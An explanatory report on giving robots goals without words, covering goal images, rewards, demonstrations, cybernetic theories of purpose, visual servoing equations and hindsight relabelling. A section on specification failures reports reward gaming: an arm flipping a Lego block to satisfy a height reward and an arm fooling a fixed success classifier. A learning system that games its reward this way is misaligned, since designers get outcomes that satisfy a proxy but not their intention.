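# Specifying Goals for Robots and Autonomous Agents Without Language

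## What it means to give a machine a goal without words

Goal specification is the part of robotics concerned with getting a machine to work towards the outcome a person has in mind. The most familiar method is a typed or spoken command, but many machines work towards goals given without words. A thermostat works towards the temperature set on its dial. A robot arm's goal can come from a photograph of the finished job, a score defined by a programmer, or whatever several recordings of a person doing the job have in common. Engineers and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what such a goal is, and whether the machine has one in any sense beyond doing what its designer intended.

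### The mug and the coaster

Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, remarks that people easily tell each other goals with words, a picture of the result, a how-to video or a mixture of these, but that conveying goals to robots takes far more work. For one task in that research, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real seven-jointed robot arm to push a mug onto a white coaster using only camera images. They counted a trial as a success only if the mug ended up completely within the coaster.

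A person could give the arm this goal by putting the mug on the coaster by hand and taking a picture with the robot's own camera. The picture is what the camera should show when the job is finished. The camera in the 2019 experiment produced colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, so each target picture is a list of 21,168 numbers. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, says such a picture defines a precise spatial layout of objects. But the picture also records which way the handle pointed and where the coaster lay, and nothing in it marks those details as unimportant.

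The same goal can take the form of a reward, a number that the arm's software receives after each step. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a similar task with a mug and a plate, in which an operator watched the arm and entered the reward on a keyboard because the researchers had no automatic way of tracking the objects. Singh and colleagues used 80 images of success to train a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a finished job, and used its output as the reward. During training, the software also showed a person 25 new images to label yes or no. After about 90 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in all ten test trials. A picture can therefore serve as the target itself or as training data for a reward. A single target picture shows one arrangement, while 80 pictures together suggest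 a condition that many arrangements meet.

A demonstration is a recorded example of the task. In the mug and plate task, a person used a keyboard to steer the arm through 15 episodes. The recordings contain 1,802 steps, or about 120 for each placement of the mug.

A goal can also be given as a sentence, such as "Put the mug on the coaster." Unlike a photograph, the sentence applies unchanged to another mug on another table, but it leaves out how to do the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a robot model from Physical Intelligence, makes this point about "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

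Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) built closely matched robot systems that took their goals in different forms, and *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* describes the information each form provides. A goal image gives only the final state, a sentence names the steps, and a demonstration also shows where to grasp, where to place, and how one step leads into the next. These differences are small for a single push of a mug, but for a task such as "turn on the stove, then move the bowl" the final image may not show the order of the steps.

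### Agents, policies and returns

Most recent work on wordless goals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, which in the 2019 experiment were desired movements of the arm's gripper. Everything outside the agent is the environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule, even the arm's motors, joints and camera belong to the environment, and the agent is only the software that picks the movements. The calculation of the reward is also outside the agent, even if it runs on the same computer, because it defines the task.

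OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. The state of the tabletop includes the weight of the mug, the friction under it and whatever is behind the arm. The observation is the 84-by-84 picture. Two different states can produce the same picture, and a machine with only the picture cannot tell them apart.

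A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation. It may be deterministic or give probabilities from which the software draws an action. In current robots it is usually a neural network, whose numerical weights change during training. A controller is any mechanism that turns observations into actions to achieve a result. The term is older and broader than "policy" and covers a thermostat as well as a trained network. Sutton and Barto note that their agent, environment and action are what engineers call the controller, the plant and the control signal.

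Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives an observation and picks an action; the world changes; the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ. What training tries to raise is the expected value of the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the arm gets three steps, γ is 0.9, and the reward is 1 after each step that leaves the mug entirely on the coaster and 0 otherwise.

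| What the arm does | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets the mug onto the coaster with its second action, then leaves it alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| Gets the mug onto the coaster with its third action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 |
| Never moves the mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pushes leave the mug in the same place, but the quicker one earns more than twice the return, so training favours it without anyone telling the arm to hurry. The formula contains nothing about mugs, so only whatever computes *r* connects the return to the mug, and that connection can fail.

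### What the person supplies, what the machine stores, and what happens

The specification is what a person supplies, such as a picture, a reward function, recordings or a sentence. The representation is whatever inside the machine stands for the target, if anything does. The outcome is what the machine brings about. The person's intention comes before all three, and no machine receives it directly. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similar scheme with three levels: what the designer wants, the proxy objective given to the system, and what the system does. It has no separate level for the representation. That is reasonable for judging results, but some of the sharpest disagreements about wordless goals are about the representation.

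A specification can fail to match the designer's intention. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down without stacking it. Similarly, a designer who rewarded the height of the mug's base, because a coaster raises it by a few millimetres, could get an upturned mug. In such cases the outcome satisfies the specification perfectly, and the fault lies in what the designer wrote.

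A machine can learn the wrong goal even when a person gives it correct examples. Singh shows an arm learning to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier as its reward. The classifier gives a success probability of 1.0 while the object is plainly not on the marker, because the arm has found a pose unlike anything in the classifier's training images. On the mug task, a classifier that stayed fixed after its initial training and made the same mistake from the first step would give rewards of 1, 1 and 1. The return would be 2.71, higher than any row in the table, even though the mug had not moved. When Singh and colleagues tried a fixed classifier on the real mug, the arm failed all ten trials. Their successful method kept retraining the classifier, using images from the arm's own practice as examples of failure.

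A machine can also store the right information about its goal and still do the wrong thing. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained image-and-text models. In six real scenes, they changed the instruction to name a different object that was in plain view and within reach. One model, π0.5, picked up the old object in 74.2% of trials and the newly named one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity could recover the new object's name with high accuracy. It is debatable whether information that is present in a network but doesn't steer it counts as a representation of the goal.

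A machine can also succeed without using its goal specification. *LangForce* (2026) reports a robot model trained with its instructions masked, leaving it only the camera images. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images alone were nearly always enough to identify the task. Similarly, if the mug always starts on the same spot, an arm that replays one fixed movement will put it on the coaster every time, with no stored target. The arm would fail if the mug were moved ten centimetres, so a success rate in familiar conditions is weak evidence of what goal a machine has.

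Even scoring the outcome requires a rule. In the mug-and-plate experiment, an episode counted as a success if the mug rested stably on the plate at any point, so it would count even if the arm then knocked the mug off.

### What counts as non-linguistic

A goal is non-linguistic if a person gives it, or a machine holds it, without words or other symbols that describe it. A person can give a goal in symbols to a machine that holds it without them, or the reverse, so this report treats giving and holding separately. Reward functions are hard to classify. A programmer who writes "1 if the mug is within the coaster, otherwise 0" has described the goal in code, which is a notation though not a natural language, but the agent receives only a number.

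Some systems use no words in either the goal or the objective used to train the network that interprets it. *RoboJEPA* (2026) converts a goal image into features, a compact list of numbers that a network computes from a picture. The software then proposes sequences of actions, predicts the features each would lead to, and carries out the first action of the sequence whose predicted features are closest to the goal's. It builds on *V-JEPA 2* (2025), whose feature-computing network learned by predicting missing parts of internet video, with no captions in the training objective.

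In other systems the person supplies only a picture, but the system processes it with components trained on language. *VEGA* (2026), a model for robot navigation, accepts part of an image as its goal. It encodes that image with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, and feeds the result into a language model. The features that represent the destination therefore depend partly on text, even though no one has described the destination. *GIFT* (2026), which adds goal images to an existing robot policy that already took commands in words, can depend on language even more. When the researchers removed the sentence and kept the image, success fell to 0% on both a grasping task and a stacking task. That policy's earlier training relied on language, however, and *RoboJEPA* is evidence that a goal image can work without a sentence when the system has never depended on one.

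Goals given in words can also be turned into pictures. In π0.7, a separate image-generating model can turn a short instruction into pictures of the near future, seen from each of the robot's cameras, and the policy acts on both the pictures and the words. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) study systems that edit a picture of the present scene to match a sentence. They warn that an unfaithful edit misleads the policy from the first step. If the sentence asks for the mug on the coaster but the edited picture shows it beside the coaster, the arm may match the picture without following the instruction. Other software goes from pictures towards text. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), one AI agent gathers the instructions, images or demonstration videos into a task definition with a goal and completion criteria, and a second agent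 reads the definition and operates the robot.

### Four views and four disputes

In the oldest of the main views, a goal is a sensor reading that the machine works to reach or keep, as in feedback control. Others hold that a controller needs no internal goal, because simple rules interacting with the surroundings can produce the result. The standard view in reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, is that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Researchers in learning from demonstrations treat the goal as something the machine infers from what a teacher does.

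These views differ on whether a trained controller has any representation of its target, and on whether the machine pursues the mug on the coaster or only the appearance of a mug on a coaster. They also differ on how much a set of examples leaves undecided about the goal behind them. The remaining question is whether, in practice, words would specify the task better than images and demonstrations do.

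## The view that a goal is a sensor reading to be reached

A thermostat compares the temperature at its sensor with the setting on its dial and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. The setting is called the reference value, and the difference between it and the current reading is called the error. On the oldest of the main views, the thermostat fully counts as a machine with a goal because it acts to reduce the error.

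### Purpose as the correction of error

This view came out of weapons research during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that closes the gap between the current state and the intended one. Engineers had long built steam-engine governors and thermostats on this principle, but the claim that the same analysis covers machines, animals and people was new.

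Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define purpose by what an object does, without considering what is inside it. They look only at the changes an object produces in its surroundings and the outside events that change the object. Their classification amounts to four questions, each asked only if the answer to the previous one is yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
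| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, like a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | Purposeful, like lifting a glass to drink | Purposeless, like the running of a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological", like a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback, like a snake's strike at a frog |
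| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat running to where a mouse is heading | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

In the final condition, the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock has no such condition because its hands pass twelve and keep moving. A gun can hit a target, but it works the same way when the shooter aims at nothing, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because signals from the target alter its course during the run. If the target ship turns, the torpedo turns too, so any explanation of the torpedo's path has to mention the ship.

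The feedback has to be negative, meaning that it opposes the error, but even negative feedback can fail. If a machine steering towards a moving light swings too far, the feedback can overcorrect, making each swing larger than the last until the machine misses. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, and his colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

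They also wanted to rescue teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to need a final cause, an event that comes after the behaviour it explains. Behaviourist psychologists rejected talk of intention and purpose for the same reason, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. Error correction needs no future cause, because the torpedo's rudder responds to the present angle between the torpedo's heading and the sound of the ship.

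Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" in their definition is vague, and they defend the concept of purpose mainly as useful. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, although their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. Perhaps the sight of the frog counts as a signal from the goal because it starts the snake's strike, even though the strike is too fast for any later signal to correct.

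### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definition covers far too much. The 1943 paper counts any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper never defines "correlation", and Taylor takes it in the ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation. Everything ends up in some relation to something, so on this reading the definition also covers a boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a wall, or a clock that runs down and stops at eleven. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out one such state as the machine's goal without implicitly bringing in the purposes of people.

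Taylor also objected that people pursue targets that are absent. They search rooms for keys that aren't there, and explorers have looked for islands that don't exist. This behaviour is plainly purposeful. Yet the 1943 definition makes the goal a relation to another object and feedback a signal from the goal, and neither is possible when there is no object.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the dispute, reports their main reply, that a machine's purposefulness concerns its own goal and the designer's aims are irrelevant. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light. They responded to the charge that their definition fits too much by widening it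 to include passive objects, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel.

This reply makes the absent target harder to handle, because the goal is now a thing that has to exist. Rózsahegyi also relays a difficulty from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A final condition lies in the future and can't send signals, so whatever guides the torpedo must be an object that is there throughout the run. The goal would then be the ship, not the collision with it. But Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that one machine may seek a light and another avoid the same light. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal must be a relation between machine and light, which the machine's internal structure determines, and that nobody can explain why it has that structure without mentioning the people who built it.

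In a rejoinder, Taylor proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, possibly tacit, that the behaviour will help satisfy it. This easily accounts for absent targets, since a person can believe that keys are somewhere they aren't. It also implies that a torpedo's behaviour isn't purposeful unless the torpedo has beliefs.

A simpler solution is to define the goal as the reference value stored in the machine, which exists whether or not anything in the world ever matches it. For example, if a thermostat's heater breaks, the room never reaches 20 degrees, but the dial is still set to 20. The 1943 paper does not offer this solution because it excludes the machine's internal structure from its analysis.

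### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers built a general theory of behaviour, perceptual control theory, on stored reference values. In 1978 he listed the 1943 paper among several attempts to deal with inner purposes, and judged that none had settled the issue because all their arguments were qualitative. His own theory came with equations that a computer could run. Its central claim is that animals and people vary their actions to control their perceptions. A perception here is just a signal inside the organism that depends on something outside it.

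Suppose a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that wanders up and down a screen. In Powers's model, the perception *p* is the height of the cursor above the target, and the reference value *r* is zero. The error is r − p, and the cursor's speed is the error multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 4 per second, a cursor 3 cm too low moves up at 12 cm per second and slows as it gets closer. The model does not predict where the target will go. With a short delay added for the person's reaction time, it reproduces people's cursor movements to within about 4% of their range. This is good evidence that such a loop is sufficient for tracking, but weaker evidence that the brain contains a signal acting as *r*, because researchers have seldom observed one directly.

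The difference between controlling a perception and controlling the world becomes visible when the sensor reading doesn't match the wider environment. If a lamp placed under a thermostat keeps its sensor four degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat will hold the sensor at 20 degrees and let the room fall to 16. An acoustic torpedo can chase a noisy decoy for the same reason. Powers used disturbances to find out what an organism controls. The experimenter gently disturbs a variable, and if the organism's actions change to cancel the disturbance, the organism is probably controlling that variable.

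This test answers part of Taylor's complaint. A stopped clock does not resist when someone moves its hands from eleven to ten, so there is no reason to call eleven its goal. But a compass needle swings back after a push, and a marble in a bowl rolls back. To exclude them, one has to look inside the object for a stored reference and a mechanism that compares readings with it, but Wiener and Rosenblueth's method ruled out looking inside.

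Powers also had an account of where an animal's reference values come from, since nobody sets them the way a person sets a thermostat. In his theory, loops form a hierarchy, and the output of a higher loop is the reference value of a lower one. When a person slides a mug towards a coaster, a high loop compares the gap they see between the two with a gap of zero. Its output sets a reference position for the hand, the loop that controls hand position sets reference angles for the joints, and still lower loops drive the muscles. This explains why spinal reflexes, which hold a limb steady against a knock, don't oppose a deliberate movement. The higher loop moves the limb by changing the value that the reflex maintains. At the top of the hierarchy, heredity and adaptation supply the values.

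From this, Powers concluded that behaviour is the work of a mechanism "capable of having inner purposes in the full humanistic sense", in a passage that appears on the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory's page *William T. Powers*. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because the tracking results concern loops near the bottom of the hierarchy. The proposed upper levels, which handle things like principles, remain mostly conceptual, and mainstream psychology has not widely adopted the theory. The more modest claim that matters for robots is that a machine can work towards a stored reading by comparing it with the current one and correcting the difference, with no description of the task.

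### Whether a thermostat contains a model of the room

A feedback controller can reliably bring something about without having a model of what it is acting on or predicting which action will work. Take a heater whose power is proportional to the error, so that each degree of error warms the room at 4 degrees per hour. If the room loses heat at 2 degrees per hour, the temperature settles half a degree below the setting, where the heater exactly makes up the loss. If someone opens a window and the loss doubles, the temperature settles a full degree below. The heater has no sensor for the window or the weather and makes no prediction about either. It applies one rule, output = constant × (reference − reading), which works as long as the heater is strong enough.

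In model-based control, a model is a set of signals or equations that relate to one another in the same way as the things they represent outside the controller. Some controllers use a model to predict the effect of each action. The heater has no model, because although its reading corresponds to the temperature, nothing in it corresponds to how the room gains and loses heat.

One reply is that the heater does have a model, because its designer built one in. The designer had to know that heat should come on when the room is cold, and had to choose a suitable constant. On this view, the heater's rule is the stored result of that reasoning, much as someone may act sensibly today on a decision they worked out last year. Without the designer's model, the heater would not exist or would not work.

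The designer's reasoning explains how the heater came about, but it is not part of how the heater works. The heater contains no model and turns itself up because of the reading, the setting and the rule. Similarly, evolution produced the spinal reflex but is not part of how the reflex works.

Another reply weakens the definition of a model, so that anything whose state carries information about its surroundings counts as a model of them. A thermostat then qualifies, but so does a thermometer, which controls nothing, so being a model in this weak sense can't explain control.

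Defenders of built-in models have a stronger argument from mathematics. For some standard problems, with linear systems and random noise of a known kind, a simple controller can issue exactly the same commands as one that explicitly computes probabilities, so an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell them apart. The heater shows that control doesn't require an internal model, but a machine that controls successfully may still have one. In the terms of the previous section, the heater's designer put the knowledge into the specification and the wiring, and the heater stores only a setting.

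### Steering by a picture

Visual servoing extends the thermostat's loop to a camera. In *Visual Servoing*, Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016) describe a version in which the reference values are positions in an image. The camera sits on a robot's wrist, and the task is to move it to a particular position relative to an object, such as a mug the robot is about to grasp. A person can put the arm in the right place once and take a picture. Software then records where a few points, such as the four corners of the mug's label, appear in the picture.

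Call the list of those recorded positions s* and the list of current positions s. The error is

e = s − s*.

A point at sideways distance *X*, vertical distance *Y* and forward distance *Z* from the camera appears in the picture at x = X/Z and y = Y/Z. If the camera moves sideways at speed *v*, *X* shrinks at that speed, so *x* changes at the rate −v/Z. The same reasoning for the other five ways a camera can move gives the rest of the interaction matrix L. Each entry is the rate at which *x* or *y* changes per unit speed of one kind of camera motion.

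| | Move sideways | Move vertically | Move forwards | Turn about sideways axis | Turn about vertical axis | Turn about line of sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in x | −1/Z | 0 | x/Z | xy | −(1 + x²) | y |
| Change in y | 0 | −1/Z | y/Z | 1 + y² | −xy | −x |

Each further point adds two more rows. If *v* now stands for all six speeds together, the features change at the rate L v. Since s* is constant, the error changes at the same rate:

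ė = L v.

The designer wants the error to die away smoothly, at a rate proportional to its size, which means ė = −λe for some positive number λ. Setting L v equal to −λe and solving for the camera's motion gives the command

v = −λ L⁺ e.

L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which equals the ordinary inverse when L has one. Otherwise it gives the motion whose effect on the picture is closest to the desired change, and the smallest such motion if there are several.

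The matrix *L* contains the depth *Z*, which a single picture doesn't provide, so a real system uses an approximation. It may estimate the depth of every point at each step, or use the matrix for the final position throughout, which requires only the depths at the goal. A robot can also measure *L* by making small camera movements and recording how the features shift. This avoids modelling and calibration, but Chaumette and colleagues note that it has no theoretical guarantee of stability.

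### A wrong depth that still works

The loop tolerates bad approximations. Suppose the camera can only slide sideways and tracks one point at depth Z = 1 m. L is the single number −1/Z, its inverse is −Z, and the command becomes v = λZe. With an error of 0.2 and λ = 0.5 per second, the camera moves at 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 m/s. The error changes at −0.1/1 = −0.1 per second, which is exactly the specified −λe.

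If the software wrongly takes the depth to be 2 m, it commands 0.2 m/s. The true depth is still 1 m, so the error shrinks at 0.2 per second, twice as fast as intended.

| Time | Error if the software uses 1 m | Error if the software uses 2 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 s | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| 4 s | 0.027 | 0.004 |

In both cases the camera stops 20 cm from where it started, with the point where it should be in the picture. The wrong belief about depth changes how fast the camera approaches but not where it stops, because each new picture shows the remaining error. A machine that calculated the whole movement in advance from a depth of 2 m would travel 40 cm, twice as far as it should.

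Chaumette and colleagues give a general condition for this tolerance. The true matrix multiplied by the approximate inverse must be positive definite, which roughly means that each command reduces the error. In the one-dimensional case, the guessed depth divided by the true depth must be positive, so any guess in front of the camera will work. A reversed sign, for example from a mirrored image, would make the error grow.

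Real cameras also limit how large the guessed depth can be, because they deliver separate pictures. If a picture arrives every tenth of a second and the camera moves at a constant speed between pictures, each new error is the old one multiplied by 1 − 0.05 × (guessed depth ÷ true depth). A guess more than 40 times the true depth makes the error change sign and grow with every picture. This is the overshoot that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in 1943.

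The command doesn't specify that the object is a mug. The same four points could lie on a box or a photograph of a mug, and the arm would move in the same way. Chaumette and colleagues contrast this with pose-based servoing, where the software needs a three-dimensional model of the object to work out the camera's position relative to it. Image-based servoing can therefore act on an object without classifying it or having a model of its shape. However, it still requires a limited form of identification, because the image-processing software has to find the same four points in each new picture before the control law can use them.

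The image-based version also has more built into it than the thermostat. L is a model in the strict engineering sense, since its entries come from the geometry of a moving camera. It describes how the image changes when the camera moves, but it represents the object only as a few points at certain depths.

### Where visual servoing fails

The error can be small even when the camera is far from the right place. With three points, four different camera positions produce the same picture coordinates, so the error is zero at all four. In some arrangements, L for three points is singular, meaning that some camera motion would leave all the coordinates momentarily unchanged. Close to such an arrangement, the formula can produce very high speeds.

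For these reasons designers usually track more than three points, which creates another problem. Four points give eight coordinates, but the camera has only six ways to move. The eight errors can combine so that L⁺e is zero although *e* is not, and the command is then to stand still. In one simulation Chaumette and colleagues show the error falling smoothly while the camera settles at such a local minimum, far from where it should be. They can prove that the camera will converge if it starts near enough to the goal, but they leave open how near. They say the region is surprisingly large in practice.

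Rotation can cause an odd failure. Suppose the camera faces a square and needs to turn by 180 degrees about its line of sight. With the matrix for the current position, the controller computes a motion to move each corner in a straight line to its target. All four lines pass through the centre of the picture, and backing away moves every corner towards the centre, so the camera backs away and never turns. For rotations about the line of sight, Chaumette and colleagues recommend recording each point's distance and angle from the centre instead of *x* and *y*, which makes the camera rotate without backing away. The goal picture is the same in both cases, so the choice of which numbers to take from a picture is part of the specification.

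The method also stops working if it loses track of its points. A hand may cover the label, or the camera's own motion may carry a corner out of view. The software then can't compute the complete error, because it has no current value to subtract s* from. This is a practical case of Taylor's absent target. The stored picture still defines what the robot should see, which the 1943 definition could not do, but it doesn't specify how to look for a mug that is out of sight, so a designer has to add a separate search routine.

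L is not enough for pushing the mug onto the coaster, because it describes how the picture changes when the camera moves past objects that stay still. A pushed mug slides, turns and sometimes tips, depending on friction and on where the gripper touches it, and no short formula covers all of that. Robot policies that take a whole goal image as input learn from data how actions change the picture.

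## Goal images in learned robot controllers

Visual servoing steers by a few tracked points, but a learned controller can use the whole image. Such a controller, called a goal-conditioned policy, takes the robot's current observation and a goal image as inputs and outputs an action. Replacing a picture of the mug on the coaster with one of the mug on a shelf changes what the arm does without retraining.

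The robot's software must learn how actions change the picture and also measure how far the current picture is from the goal. Finding a good measure has probably caused more trouble than predicting the effects of actions.

### One value function for many goals

A value function estimates how much return an agent will collect. One form, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. An agent with an accurate Q can act well by picking the action with the highest value. But Q depends on the reward function, so a Q learned for the coaster goal is no use for the shelf goal.

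In 2015 Schaul and colleagues made the goal *g* a third input, giving Q(s, a, g), and called the result a universal value function approximator. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain how to train one. Each goal has its own reward function r_g. The software draws a starting state and a goal at random, keeps the goal fixed for the whole attempt, and adjusts the network until its estimates satisfy the Bellman equation:

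Q(s, a, g) = r_g + γ max Q(s′, a′, g).

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the network takes the goal as an input, what it learns about one goal can carry over to similar goals it has never practised.

Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a test that a state passes or fails. The test can cover the whole state or only part of it, such as an object's left-right position. In their robot experiments, the goal was a target position for a box or puck, given as three coordinates and not yet as an image.

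The simplest reward for such a test is −1 after every step that fails it and 0 after every step that passes. This reward is easy to write down but very hard to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of on-off switches, where each action flips one switch and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping switches at random will practically never receive any reward but −1. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only with 13 or fewer switches.

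### Relabelling a miss as a hit

Andrychowicz and colleagues developed hindsight experience replay, a method for learning from attempts that miss their goal. The software stores each attempt with its intended goal, then stores it again with a goal that the attempt actually reached. Similarly, a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net has learned how to score in a net further to the right.

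Suppose the arm is meant to push a mug to the 30 cm mark on a table, but three pushes get it only to 22 cm.

| Push | Mug moves | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 22 cm | Value if the goal is 22 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 8 cm | −1 | −1 | −1.98 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 15 to 22 cm | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the original goal, each of the three pushes gets a reward of −1, and the network learns almost nothing from the attempt. With the goal changed to 22 cm, the third push gets a reward of 0, and its value is also 0 if the mug then stays where it is. Working backwards from there with γ = 0.98, the Bellman equation gives the second push a value of −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1 and the first a value of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. An arm that never reached its goal would get −1 at every step, for a discounted total of −50, so the new values are evidence that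 all three pushes were useful for getting a mug to 22 cm.

The relabelled record is still accurate, because the way a mug slides doesn't depend on which goal the arm was given. The same pushes are therefore evidence about either goal. However, the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for another goal.

With relabelling, the same algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 50 switches. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to push a box, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm did all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling, but learned none of them without it. A trial counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the sliding puck. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained on perfect position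 readings, and after retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in the readings, it succeeded in all five.

The best results came from using random states from later in the same attempt as replacement goals, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original. The robot mastered the sliding-puck task only with this method. Relabelling with later states is still standard, and *GCHR* (2025) builds on it.

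Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several ways of rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to the target, but the arm couldn't solve any of the three tasks with them, with or without relabelling. These rewards penalize the arm for pushing the box the wrong way, so an arm that can't yet push accurately may learn to leave the box alone. The researchers saw this happen.

Relabelling can't replace exploration. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the method still needs random attempts to reach the goals that matter, and that the chance of this falls exponentially with their distance from the start. For example, an arm that never lifts the mug will get many relabelled examples of leaving it on the table but none of lifting it.

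The idea transfers easily to images, because every frame in a recording is a goal image for the actions that came before it. A policy can learn by imitation from these pairs of images and actions, without anyone describing or labeling them. But if the policy learns from a reward, the software has to check whether the current image matches the goal image.

### Why pixels are a poor measure of distance

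Subtracting the goal image from the current image, the obvious way to compare them, can give a larger error for a change in lighting than for a misplaced object. Suppose a grey image is 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and shows a mug that covers 100 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5. A misplaced mug changes 200 pixels, 100 where the mug is and 100 where it should be, so the squared error is 200 × 0.5² = 50. If the mug is in the right place but sunlight brightens every pixel by 0.1, the squared error is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, twice the error for the misplaced mug.

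| Current picture | Pixels that differ from the goal | Difference in each | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug 60 pixels from its place | 200 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Mug 15 pixels from its place | 200 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Mug half overlapping its place | 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Mug in its place, brighter light | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

The first two rows show another defect. Moving the mug from 60 pixels away to 15 doesn't change the error, which starts to fall only once the mug overlaps its goal position. Until then, the error doesn't indicate which way the arm should push. The arm also usually covers far more of the image than the mug, so a controller that minimises pixel error mostly learns to put the arm in the right pose.

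There are two main repairs. Researchers can learn a distance from experience, or they can convert both pictures into features and compare those.

### Learning a distance from experience

A useful measure of a robot's distance from its goal is how likely an action is to lead there, and how soon. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a network can learn this measure by distinguishing images that actually followed an action from images chosen at random.

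The network is a critic, meaning that it scores actions. One half turns the current state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other half turns a goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score f is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

To train the critic, the software picks a moment in a recording and pairs it with a picture from later in the same recording. The gap is one step with probability 1 − γ, two steps with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on, so shorter gaps are more likely. The software also pairs the moment with a picture drawn at random from all the recordings. The critic learns to give high scores to the real futures and low scores to the random pictures. This is hindsight relabelling again, because the goals in the real pairs are what the robot went on to reach.

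In the standard version of this training, where the critic judges pairs one at a time, a perfectly trained critic gives

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

The numerator is the discounted probability of reaching *g* after taking action *a*, and the denominator is how common *g* is in the recordings overall. Only the numerator depends on the action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to reach the goal soon.

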